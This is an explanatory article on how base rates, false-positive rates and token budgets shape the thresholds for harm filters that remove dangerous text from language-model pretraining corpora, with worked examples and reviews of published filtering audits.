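# Base rates and token budgets in setting thresholds for pretraining harm filters

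## What does a harm filter do to a pretraining corpus?

A harm filter scores the text intended for training a language model and removes whatever scores above a chosen level for harmful content. Developers run it before pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict each next piece of an enormous body of text (the corpus). Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from this stage, so if the corpus contains no instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, the finished model is much less likely to be able to produce them.

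Developers can also let a model learn such material and try to suppress it afterwards, but this tends to work badly. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, which describes experiments at the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) write that methods for deleting knowledge after pretraining can leave some of it behind or damage other abilities. The problem is worse for models whose weights anyone can download, because anyone can retrain them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on a corpus with certain biology text removed, then attacked them by training them on 300 million tokens of that kind of text. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as well as models protected only after pretraining.

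### Tokens and corpora

A token is the unit of text a model processes, such as a short word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens. Developers measure training runs in tokens, and current runs use tens of trillions. Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives a figure of 30 trillion for the main pretraining run of the company's MAI-Base-1 model. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion for the largest model it covers.

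These figures are in slightly different units. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training on about 12.5 trillion tokens, but with a tokenizer that can merge several words into one token. It estimates that the same text would exceed 15 trillion tokens in any of the other tokenizers it compares.

Most of the text comes from the web. Microsoft AI drew on its own crawl and on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and added PDFs, books, journals and public computer code. Before training, Microsoft's pipeline extracts the words from each web page, removes adult and legally restricted material, deletes duplicates and filters for quality. The company also runs the whole corpus through a safety filter and a filter for personal information. How much harmful text is left for a harm filter to find therefore depends partly on what the other steps have already removed.

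### From a definition to a filtered corpus

Building a filter starts with deciding what counts as harmful. Chen and colleagues targeted information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for some of their classifiers they defined the target in a "constitution", a document setting out what is and is not acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues targeted what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, meaning facts about viruses, genetics and laboratory technique that are harmless in themselves but closely related to what a weapon-maker would need. Before any software runs, this choice determines how much of the corpus counts as harmful.

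The next step is to collect labelled examples. O'Brien and colleagues assembled 198,184 documents: proxy documents and general biology documents that experts had labelled, plus ordinary text that a language model had labelled. They needed the general biology because a classifier that has seen only virology papers as harmful examples and recipes as harmless ones will learn that biology is harmful.

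The developer uses the labels to train a classifier, a program that takes a document and returns a score. The cheapest option is a word list, which is barely a classifier. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits four widely used filters, including a list of sexual vocabulary that developers used to clean the web corpus C4. A much more expensive option is to ask a large language model whether each document breaks the rules. Chen and colleagues tried several methods in this range and graded most of them by F1, a combined measure of how much harmful text a classifier finds and how little else it flags, where 1 is perfect. A large model with written instructions scored 0.96, and a much smaller model that they had trained for the job scored 0.94. They used the small one because running the large one over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much.

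The test scores were a poor guide to how the filters performed on the corpus. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test on, so they had a language model write some by answering harmless science questions and dangerous weapons questions. The large model did best on this synthetic test. But when they added it as a second check on the corpus, the models trained on the result did slightly better on weapons questions than models trained with no filter. They suggest that this happened because real web documents differ from the synthetic ones. If they are right, error rates on a synthetic test set are limited evidence of what a filter does to trillions of tokens of web text.

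Scoring every document takes a lot of computation, so developers often filter in stages. O'Brien and colleagues first search each document for words on a blocklist, which they built by having a language model pull key terms from 24,453 biology papers. Roughly nine in ten documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the corpus without further review. The rest go to a trained classifier. The full run took about a day and a half on 80 processors, and they estimate that the classifier stage used 0.83% of the computation that went into training the model. The classifier can clear benign documents that the blocklist flagged, but harmful documents with fewer than two listed terms never reach it and stay in the corpus.

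The classifier gives each document a score, and someone has to choose a cut-off, called the threshold. Chen and colleagues chose 0.939. That figure is meaningful only for their classifier, because another might score the same documents quite differently. Once the threshold is set, the developer deletes every document that scores above it and trains the model on the rest.

### Four outcomes and three rates

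Each document is either harmful or benign under the chosen definition, and the filter either removes it or keeps it.

| | Filter removes it | Filter keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| **Benign** | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Three rates summarise the table.

- Recall is the share of harmful text that the filter removes: TP / (TP + FN).
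- The false-positive rate is the share of benign text that the filter removes: FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision is the share of removed text that is harmful: TP / (TP + FP).

Suppose a developer tests a filter on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign documents, and it removes 900 of the harmful ones and 20 of the benign ones. Recall is 90%, the false-positive rate is 2%, and precision is 900 out of 920, or about 98%.

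People often confuse the share of *removed text* that is benign with the share of *benign text* that the filter removes. Both fractions have the same numerator, the 20 benign documents that the filter removed. Dividing by the 920 documents removed gives 2.2%, which is one minus precision. Dividing by the 1,000 benign documents gives 2.0%, the false-positive rate. The two are nearly the same on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign documents, which may be why people keep confusing them. In a real corpus harmful text is rare, so they differ widely. A filter can remove a tiny share of the benign text while benign text still makes up most of what it removes.

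The false-positive rate also depends on whether one counts documents or tokens. A filter that judges whole documents removes a long textbook as a single item, just like a forum post. If the documents it wrongly removes are mainly long ones, the false-positive rate will be higher in tokens than in documents, and the developer trains on tokens.

### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold removes more text of both kinds. Take the same imaginary test set at three settings:

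| Threshold | Harmful removed (of 1,000) | Benign removed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 5 |
| Middle | 900 | 20 |
| Low | 980 | 150 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle removes 200 more harmful documents and 15 more benign ones. Lowering it from middle to low removes only 80 more harmful documents and 130 more benign ones. These numbers are made up, but the pattern is typical. Blatantly harmful documents get very high scores, so they are removed first. Further down, harmful and benign documents have similar scores, so the filter can't remove one kind without the other.

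A classifier's receiver operating characteristic curve plots its recall against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Choosing a threshold means choosing a point on this curve, so getting more recall at the same false-positive rate takes a better classifier. A multi-stage pipeline offers a cruder version of the same choice. O'Brien and colleagues made their stronger filter by switching off the classifier and removing everything the blocklist caught, much like lowering a threshold.

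The base rate, meaning the share of the corpus that is harmful under the stated definition, does not appear on the curve. Recall is measured only on harmful text and the false-positive rate only on benign text, so doubling the amount of harmful text changes neither. It does change precision, which depends on both groups, and F1, which is calculated from precision and recall. This is a second reason not to read much into a score of 0.94 from a test set, because the same classifier at the same threshold would get a lower F1 on a corpus where harmful documents were scarcer.

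The curve stays fixed only while the kinds of benign text in the corpus stay the same. If a developer replaces cooking blogs with virology journals, the corpus may be no more harmful than before, but a bioweapons filter will probably make more mistakes on it. Virology journals are near-boundary text, benign material that resembles the filter's target. A false-positive rate measured on general web pages may be much lower than the rate on a collection of scientific papers.

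To choose a threshold, Chen and colleagues trained models on corpora filtered at different thresholds and compared how far their scores fell on weapons questions and on ordinary benchmarks. They picked a setting where the ordinary benchmarks showed no significant drop. This method tests what the developer cares about, but it requires pretraining a model for each threshold. Using the classifier's default threshold takes much less compute, and the audit in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* did this for the two of its four filters that return continuous scores. However, a default reflects somebody else's trade-off, and there is no particular reason for it to suit a new corpus.

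### The token budget

How much a false positive harms the model depends on what the developer trains on in place of the removed text. That replacement depends on the developer's token budget and the number of unique tokens available.

Computing power sets the number of tokens a model is trained on. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) used for each token and D is the number of tokens. MAI-Base-1 uses about 35 billion parameters per token, so training on 30 trillion tokens takes around 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Once a developer has settled the model's size and the machine time, D follows. The machine time is a big commitment. Microsoft trained the successor model on 16,000 processors for 38 days, or about 14.6 million processor-hours, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle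 ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* (October 2026). Filtering the corpus does not reduce that allocation, so the developer still has to find the same number of tokens to train on.

The second quantity is unique tokens, the number of tokens in the corpus when each is counted once, however often the developer trains on it. One full pass over the corpus is an epoch, so training tokens divided by unique tokens gives the average number of epochs. The unique token count depends on how thoroughly the developer removes duplicates. Microsoft AI removes both exact and near copies. For some material, it also uses a language model's representations to group documents with similar meanings, then keeps only a few from each group.

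Microsoft AI trained MAI-Base-1 on 30 trillion tokens drawn from 29.2 trillion unique tokens, an average of 1.03 epochs. Repetition varied widely between sources, because developers choose how much of each source to use. Microsoft AI went over its 0.3 trillion tokens of mathematics 5.28 times on average and its code 2.22 times. It went over general web text only 0.55 times, so at least 3.6 trillion tokens of that text were never used in training.

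A developer can make up for the text a filter removes by drawing on spare text, called a replacement pool, or by repeating some of the text that remains. Chen and colleagues used the first method. They started with more documents than they needed, so the filtered and unfiltered corpora ended up with the same number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues used the second, training their filtered models for slightly more than one epoch to reach the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered model.

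In a run like Microsoft's, the effect of wrongly removing a page depends on the kind of text. The developer can replace a general web page from trillions of unused tokens, though it presumably took the best pages first. There are no unused pages of mathematics, so if the filter wrongly removes one, the developer can add another kind of text or repeat the remaining mathematics. Microsoft AI allows at most eight repetitions of any dataset, because the returns diminish and the model may start to memorise.

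## Why does a filter with a small error rate remove mostly benign text?

Almost all of a pretraining corpus is benign, so a filter that wrongly removes a small fraction of the benign text can remove more benign text than the corpus has harmful text. The size of the difference depends on the base rate p, the recall r and the false-positive rate f, all measured here in tokens.

Harmful text makes up a fraction p of the corpus and the filter removes a fraction r of it, so the harmful text removed comes to pr of the corpus. Benign text makes up the other 1 − p, and the filter removes a fraction f of that, which comes to (1 − p)f of the corpus. So:

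- Removed share of the corpus = pr + (1 − p)f
- Precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)
- Removal ratio = (1 − p)f / (pr)

The removal ratio is the number of benign tokens removed for each harmful one. It carries the same information as precision, which equals 1 / (1 + removal ratio), but it is easier to read when precision is very low.

Take a corpus of 10 trillion tokens with a base rate of 0.1%. It contains 10 billion harmful tokens and 9.99 trillion benign ones. A filter with 95% recall removes 9.5 billion of the harmful tokens, and the benign loss depends on f:

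| False-positive rate | Harmful tokens removed | Benign tokens removed | Precision | Removal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5 billion | about 10 billion | 49% | 1.05 |
| 1% | 9.5 billion | about 100 billion | 8.7% | 10.5 |
| 5% | 9.5 billion | about 500 billion | 1.9% | 53 |

If a filter removes 95% of the harmful text in this corpus and 1% of the benign text, more than nine-tenths of what it removes is benign. The corpus has 999 times as much benign text as harmful text, so 1% of the benign text is about ten times as much as all the harmful text.

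Better recall hardly helps unless recall is very poor. With perfect recall, the filter would remove 10 billion harmful tokens instead of 9.5 billion, and at a 1% false-positive rate the ratio of benign to harmful tokens removed would improve only from 10.5 to 10. Recall matters more for the test described in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which checks whether a particular document was in a model's training data. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test detected 3.8% of the training documents. If 0.2% of the documents examined were training documents, its precision would be 0.8%. A test with 95% recall would have a precision of 16%, so most of the documents it flagged would still be false positives.

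### The break-even rate

The filter removes equal amounts of harmful and benign text when (1 − p)f = pr. Solving for f gives the break-even false-positive rate:

f = pr / (1 − p)

In the example, the break-even rate is 0.095%, or about one benign token in 1,050. When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the break-even rate is roughly pr, a little below the base rate. So if the false-positive rate is higher than the base rate, you can expect most of the removed text to be benign.

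For nine in ten removed tokens to be harmful, the filter could wrongly remove only about one benign token in 9,500, which is one-ninth of the break-even rate.

It's hard to verify rates this low. Suppose a developer runs the filter on 1,000 benign documents and it makes no mistakes. A standard statistical rule is that zero errors in n trials rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3/n, which here is 0.3%. At that rate, if documents were all about the same length, the filter would remove 30 billion benign tokens from the example corpus and its precision would be 24%. To show that the filter beats break-even, the developer would need to test it on more than 3,000 benign documents without an error.

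### The base-rate fallacy

The base-rate fallacy is judging how likely a flagged item is to be genuine from the detector's accuracy alone, without considering how common genuine items are. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* traces the observation to Meehl and Rosen in 1955. They noticed that their colleagues confused the chance that a patient with a condition shows a certain sign with the chance that a patient who shows the sign has the condition.

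The best-known example comes from breast cancer screening. As the Association for Psychological Science's *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care* recounts, David Eddy asked American physicians how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have cancer. He told them that 1% of the women had cancer, that the test detected 80% of cancers and that it gave a false positive for 9.6% of healthy women. About 95 in 100 physicians answered around 75%, but the correct answer is just under 8%.

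The problem is much easier to solve with counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive, while about 95 of the 990 healthy women also test positive. So about 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* reports an experiment in which physicians got this kind of question right in 10% of cases when they saw probabilities and in 46% when they saw counts. Counting tokens helps with filters for the same reason, since a 1% false-positive rate is easier to dismiss than the 100 billion tokens it would remove from 10 trillion benign ones.

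Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* brought the argument to computer security in 2000. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are break-ins. If a detector caught both break-ins and raised a false alarm on about one in 100,000 harmless events, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000 harmless events, staff would face about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms would be real. Recall again made little difference. At the lower false-alarm rate, catching 70% of break-ins instead of all of them reduced precision only from 66% to 58%.

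The problem persisted in computer security over the next two decades. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) found that false-alarm rates had improved by a factor of ten at best since Axelsson's article, while the volume of data had grown by more than that. Erbacher applied a fairly typical rate of 0.37% to one organisation's network traffic from 2011 and calculated about 443,000 false alarms an hour, enough to keep about 37,000 analysts busy on every shift.

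Erbacher also found that security researchers use "false alarm rate" for several quantities. In some papers it means the false-positive rate, and in others it means one minus precision. In the 10-trillion-token example with f at 1%, the first is 1% and the second is 91%, so a reader who mistakes one for the other will be wrong by a factor of about 90.

The precision formula above is Bayes' rule, the theorem for reversing a conditional probability, applied to a corpus. Other fields have their own names for the same arithmetic. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) treats examples such as the prosecutor's fallacy in court cases and the poor predictive value of medical screening as consequences of Bayes' rule.

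### Precision on a test set

Precision depends on the base rate p, so a precision figure from one collection of text is a poor guide to precision in another with a different base rate. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how far off such an estimate can be. They used a detector that finds the times of major economic announcements by scanning stock-index futures for sudden price moves. They could check every detection against official calendars, which list the real announcements.

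The detector was tested on three sets of dates. In the first, every date had a real announcement, and precision was 100%. In the second, 82% of the dates had one, and precision was 91%. In the third, only 10.5% did, and precision fell to 18%. Averaging the first two results would have suggested a precision of about 95% on the third. The precision formula, given the third set's base rate, predicted 17.7%.

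The detector was bad all along. Based on Huang and colleagues' counts, it wrongly accepted about 31% of the dates without announcements in the second set and about 35% in the third. Testing on the first set could not reveal this because every date in it had an announcement, and the second set had only 36 dates without one.

Test sets for harm filters often contain a larger share of harmful text than the raw web does. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) labelled 3 million web pages to build the classifier HarmFormer and kept 258,000 of them for training and testing. It left out many of the safe pages so that the classes would be better balanced. This is sensible for training, but the classifier's precision on the test pages will overstate its precision on the raw web. Erbacher gives a security example in which attacks made up 40% of the test data.

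A hypothetical filter with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate has a precision of 98% on a balanced test set, but its precision on the 10-trillion-token corpus would be 4.3%. A developer should therefore take recall and the false-positive rate from a test and calculate precision using an estimate of the corpus's base rate. Even this calculation assumes that the benign text in the test resembles the benign text in the corpus.

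### What low precision costs

Low precision is a serious defect in intrusion detection. Axelsson concluded that false alarms should be judged against the number of real intrusions, because a person has to respond to every alarm and will start ignoring a system that is usually wrong. But nobody has to investigate the documents that a harm filter deletes. When the filter deletes benign text, the model loses what it would have learned from it, and that loss depends on how much benign text is deleted and what kind it is.

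Keep recall at 95% and the false-positive rate at 1%, and let harmful text become rarer:

| Base rate | Harmful tokens removed | Benign tokens removed | Removal ratio | Share of benign text lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 billion | 99 billion | 1.04 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 billion | 99.9 billion | 10.5 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.95 billion | 99.99 billion | 105 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 0.095 billion | 100 billion | 1,053 | 1% |

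From the top row to the bottom, the removal ratio rises about a thousandfold, and it would keep rising without limit as harmful text became rarer. The benign loss barely changes, going from 99 billion tokens to 100 billion, because the filter removes the same share of benign text in both rows and the bottom corpus contains only slightly more of it.

A filter with higher precision can remove more benign text than one with lower precision. Suppose one developer filters a 10-trillion-token corpus in which 5% of the text is harmful, with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Precision is 50%, and the developer loses 475 billion benign tokens. Another developer has a corpus of the same size in which 0.001% of the text is harmful, and uses a filter with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. Precision is below 1%, but the developer loses only 10 billion benign tokens.

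So low precision alone doesn't show that a filter removes too much benign text. The removal ratio is still useful in deciding whether to run the filter, because it measures how many benign tokens are lost for each harmful token removed. In the bottom row of the table, the filter removes 100 billion benign tokens along with 95 million harmful ones. That loss may be justified if the harmful text explains how to make a nerve agent, but may not be if it is merely rude. To decide, the developer also has to estimate how much damage the harmful tokens would do and how useful the benign ones are.

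The benign documents a filter removes are sometimes worth very little. *CleanBase* (2026) describes a method for removing malicious documents from the databases that chatbots search for answers. It reports that wrongly deleting some benign documents may have a negligible effect if others contain the same information. Pretraining differs because the model learns from the text instead of looking things up in it, but much of the web is similarly repetitive.

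How much harm false positives do also depends on what the developer does with flagged text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a check of 975 documents that a safety classifier had rated as severely harmful. The check confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found 61% to be benign. The team still chose a threshold that would catch as much as possible, because they were adding written reflections to flagged documents instead of deleting them, so a false positive only added an unnecessary comment to a harmless page.

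When harmful text is rare, the share of benign text lost, f, is also fairly easy to estimate. Nearly everything the filter removes is benign, so f is close to the share of the whole corpus removed. In the main example with f at 1%, the filter removes 1.09% of the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred on the side of removing too much, and their blocklist removed 8.42% of their pretraining documents. If 1% of all the documents had met their definition of harmful, the blocklist would have removed at least 7.5% of the benign ones.

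But f is an average over all benign text, and a small average can still mean a large loss in one subject. Suppose biology makes up 2% of the 10-trillion-token corpus, or 200 billion tokens. A bioweapons filter with a 1% false-positive rate removes about 100 billion benign tokens. If they are all biology, the training data loses half its biology, while the overall false-positive rate is still 1%. So a developer needs the false-positive rate on near-boundary text as well as on the whole corpus.

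### Average and marginal removal ratios

The removal ratios so far are averages over all the text the filter removes. A developer deciding whether to lower the threshold needs the marginal ratio, which counts only the additional text the lower threshold would remove and is usually much worse than the average.

Here is one imaginary classifier at three thresholds on the same 10-trillion-token corpus. Each row's marginal ratio compares that threshold with the one above it.

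| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful removed | Benign removed | Average ratio | Marginal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 7 billion | 10 billion | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 9.5 billion | 100 billion | 10.5 | 36 |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 9.9 billion | 500 billion | 50 | 999 |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low removes another 0.4 billion harmful tokens and another 400 billion benign ones. One token in 1,000 of this additional text is harmful, the same proportion as in the unfiltered corpus. This is still better than deleting at random from the text the middle threshold keeps, where only about one token in 20,000 is harmful. A developer who saw only the low threshold's average of 50 benign tokens removed per harmful one would overestimate the efficiency of this last step by a factor of twenty.

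Conversely, a developer using the low threshold could recover 400 billion benign tokens by moving back to the middle one, but would let through 0.4 billion more harmful tokens.

The marginal ratio is worse than the average for any classifier whose curve of recall against false-positive rate rises steeply and then flattens. If a small change in the threshold raises recall by Δr and the false-positive rate by Δf, then:

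- Average ratio = ((1 − p) / p) × (f / r)
- Marginal ratio = ((1 − p) / p) × (Δf / Δr)

The fraction r/f is the slope of the line from the bottom-left corner of the graph to the current point, and Δr/Δf is the slope of the curve at that point. A flattening curve is less steep than the line, so dividing by the curve's slope gives the larger ratio. The factor (1 − p)/p is the same in both formulas, so rarer harmful text increases both ratios by the same factor.

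The slope of the curve at a given score is how many times as common that score is among harmful documents as among benign ones. If a score is 100 times as common among harmful documents, the slope is 100 and the marginal ratio on the example corpus is about 10. If the score is equally common in both groups, the slope is 1 and the marginal ratio is 999.

Axelsson argues that a good detector's curve should flatten steadily. If the curve fell below the straight line joining the points for two thresholds, a developer could do better by choosing randomly between those thresholds for each document, which would give performance on that line. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) also proves that an optimal curve never becomes steeper as the false-positive rate rises.

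Real classifiers don't always give the highest scores to the worst documents. The classifier in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* wrongly rated some documents as severe, typically domain-registration lookups, search-engine spam, chemical safety sheets and source code. If a lot of harmless material has the very highest scores, the curve starts shallow and then becomes steeper, so lowering the threshold can improve the average ratio for a while. A developer can check for this by labelling a sample of documents from each band of scores, which also gives the marginal ratio for each band directly.

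## How rare is harmful text, and what have published filters removed?

The last section used made-up base rates. Real ones are scarce because nobody has read enough of a web corpus to count its harmful pages. Researchers usually publish a flagged share instead, which is the fraction of pages that a classifier labelled harmful. That fraction depends heavily on the classifier and the definition of harm it uses.

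### How much web text classifiers flag

*Towards Safer Pretraining* reports the share of pages flagged in a sample of 3 million web pages, with a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. C4 and FineWeb are cleaned-up corpora built from Common Crawl. OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni labelled every page using written rules that covered five kinds of harm. It marked a page toxic if it promoted one of these harms or helped people carry it out, and topical if it only discussed the subject. For example, a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic, while IBM's explanation of ethical hacking is topical.

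| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| **Toxic in any category** | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| **Topical in any category** | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

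The toxic categories add up to more than the toxic total because one page can fall into several. "Ideological harm" mostly means misinformation, conspiracy theories and political propaganda. The table has no category for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it gives no base rate for the text that worries developers most.

FineWeb is heavily cleaned, yet its toxic share is almost the same as raw Common Crawl's. It has much less pornography, but the share of pages on self-inflicted harm, mainly extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts, is nearly twice as high. This is partly because quality filters remove many shopping pages, so news, health and law make up more of what remains. The same shift explains why the topical share triples. FineWeb has about 2.7 topical pages for every toxic one. If a filter recognised these subjects perfectly but couldn't tell promotion from discussion, its precision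 on FineWeb would be about 27%, assuming no page belongs to both groups.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) measured the effect of quality filters on harmful text more directly. The study ran seven published filtering methods over five samples of Common Crawl, each of about 100,000 English pages, and looked at sentences that mention people listed in Wikidata. One quality filter, which favours text resembling pages that Reddit users had upvoted, kept 55% of these sentences overall but 69% of those that harm filters had flagged. This raised the flagged share by about a quarter. A developer who measures a base rate on the raw web should therefore measure it again after filtering for quality.

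The harm filters in the same experiment often flagged different sentences. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, flagged 459 sentences. A program called profanity-check flagged 2,155, and a classifier trained on abusive online comments flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the comment classifier did. The two word lists also differed. A list of mostly sexual vocabulary removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A list of hate-speech terms removed less than 1% of mentions in every group, and one of its five most frequent matches was the phrase "married to".

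Even under a fixed definition, different models label pages differently. For *Towards Safer Pretraining*, two experts labelled 491 pages by hand, and the team gave the same instructions to several language models. GPT-4 Omni found 79% of the toxic pages, Gemini 2 Flash found 55%, Gemma 2 found 23%, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 found 3%. The team had tuned the wording for GPT-4 Omni, so these results don't compare the models fairly. Still, a survey that used Gemma 2 would probably have reported much less toxic text than one that used GPT-4 Omni.

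Harm filters usually account for a small part of the text that developers discard. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report for a family of open models, describes a pipeline that starts with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents. Filtering out pages with banned words in their web addresses removed about 1% of them. The whole first round of cleaning, which also included checks on length, repetition and language, removed 84.9%.

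### From a flagged share to a base rate

A flagged share includes benign pages that the classifier got wrong and leaves out harmful pages that it missed. If s is the flagged share, the formula from the last section gives s = pr + (1 − p)f. Solving for the base rate:

p = (s − f) / (r − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

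Suppose a filter flags 4.7% of a corpus, with a false-positive rate of 4% and recall of 90%. Then the base rate of harmful text is (4.7 − 4) / (90 − 4), or about 0.8%. The flagged share is almost six times the base rate, and only about 16% of the flagged text is harmful.

The answer is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. Here is the same filter, still flagging 4.7% with 90% recall, under different assumptions about f:

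| False-positive rate | Implied base rate | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2% | 100% |
| 1% | 4.2% | 80% |
| 3% | 2.0% | 37% |
| 4% | 0.8% | 16% |
| 4.5% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 4.7% | 0% | 0% |

Raising the false-positive rate f from 4% to 4.5% cuts the estimated base rate by more than two-thirds. Recall matters much less. With f at 4%, lowering recall from 90% to 60% raises the estimate from 0.8% to 1.25%. To measure a false-positive rate near 4% to within a quarter of a percentage point, a developer would need about 24,000 labelled benign documents that resemble the benign text in the corpus.

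The survey figures show that this is hard in practice. On the 491 hand-labelled pages, GPT-4 Omni's toxic labels had a precision of 87% and a recall of 79%. The experts assigned 167 toxic labels. If each was on a different page, the model wrongly marked about 20 of the 324 other pages as toxic, a false-positive rate of 6%. But it marked only 4.1% of Common Crawl as toxic, which is below that rate, so the formula gives a negative base rate.

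A negative answer means that the false-positive rate from the test doesn't apply to the corpus, in this case because the test pages were much harder to judge than typical pages. The team chose them mainly from roughly 50,000 that an earlier prompt had flagged in a search of a million pages for anything remotely connected with harm. Without a false-positive rate for ordinary pages, the correction can only give an upper limit. If the model made no false positives, 5.2% of Common Crawl would be toxic, and any false positives would lower that figure.

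There is a second way to estimate the base rate, which avoids f altogether. Take a random sample of the documents that the classifier flagged, relabel them carefully, and work out the precision. The harmful text caught is then s × precision, and dividing by recall gives the base rate:

p = s × precision / r

This needs far fewer labels, because all the false positives are among the flagged documents. It still needs an estimate of recall, which means looking for harmful documents among those the classifier didn't flag.

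### An audit of flagged documents

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used a classifier to score documents from Dolma 3, an open corpus, from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). With each document counted once, 77.4% scored 0, 9.7% scored 1 and 8.2% scored 2. The remaining 4.7% scored 3 or higher, which the paper treated as harmful, including the 1.0% of all documents that scored 5.

The harmful group made up 27.6 billion of the 500 billion tokens, or 5.5%. The difference from 4.7% may come partly from document length and partly from repetition, since the training corpus repeats some high-quality documents two to seven times.

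The team then had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rescore two samples. Of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe, Claude rated 2.7% severe. It scored 61% at 0 or 1, which the team counted as benign, and the rest in between. In the other sample, 1,000 documents with scores of 3 or 4, Claude lowered the score for 85% of the 3s and 98% of the 4s.

These numbers limit how high precision could be at the team's threshold. At most 15% of the documents scored 3 belonged at 3 or above, and at most 39% of those scored 5 did. The limit is looser for documents scored 4, because one whose score the audit lowered may still be a 3. But even if every document scored 4 belonged at 3 or above, precision would be only 38%. Documents that were both flagged and harmful would then make up about 1.8% of the corpus instead of 4.7%, and the real share is probably lower.

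The drop is much larger for severe documents. The classifier rated 1.0% of documents severe, and 2.7% of those is 0.027% of the corpus. Claude also found three severe documents among the 1,000 with scores of 3 or 4. Documents with those scores make up 3.7% of the corpus, so this adds roughly 0.011%. The total is about 0.04% of the corpus, compared with the classifier's 1.0%.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) designed the classifier to err toward flagging text as unsafe, because they were willing to lose some safe text to keep unsafe text out of the pretraining data. Almost all of their ordinary web text was safe, so they added 9,000 toxic examples from the forum 4chan and two research datasets. When training the larger versions of the classifier, they weighted unsafe examples 100 times as heavily as safe ones.

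Their definition is also broad. On the scale they gave the labelling model, a document can score 3 for "brief mentions of weaponry, self-harm, or crimes without detailed descriptions", so a local newspaper would probably score at least 3. Some language models also score erratically even when given the scale. One small model that Maini and colleagues tested as a grader but didn't adopt gave a page of kindergarten Christmas worksheets a 3, citing illegal activity.

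The audit only compares one model with another, and nobody checked Claude's scores for those samples against human labels. It also found only three severe documents in 1,000, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06% to 0.9%.

More importantly, the team sampled no documents that scored below 3, so, as it notes, the audit can't measure false negatives. About 95% of the corpus scores below 3. If one in 1,000 of those documents were severe, they would add 0.095 percentage points to the base rate, more than twice the 0.04% found at scores of 3 or above. By the rule of three from the last section, ruling that out would take a sample of about 3,000 low-scoring documents with no severe ones. So 0.04% is best read as a rough lower estimate of the share of documents that Claude would judge severe.

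### What a bioweapons filter flagged

O'Brien and colleagues report removal shares for a narrower target. Their blocklist flagged 8.42% of pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million. They then passed those documents to the trained classifier with its threshold at 0.5, and it flagged about one in nine of them. Those 3.9 million documents were 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

Some of those eight may be genuine targets that the classifier missed, but another set of numbers in the paper gives almost the same ratio. To get training examples from the web, the team had a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, judge about 75,000 documents that the blocklist had flagged. The model judged 11.4% of them to contain the target knowledge, a figure calculated by adding up the paper's counts. If the sample was representative, the blocklist removed 7.8 benign documents for each target document.

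The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier learned partly from Llama's labels. Still, the precision method gives a rough base rate. Multiplying the 8.42% flagged share by 11.4% and dividing by the blocklist's reported recall of 98% gives about 1% of documents. The implied false-positive rate on the corpus is about 7.5%. The target was proxy knowledge, which is harmless in itself, so text that would directly help someone build a bioweapon must be far rarer than 1%.

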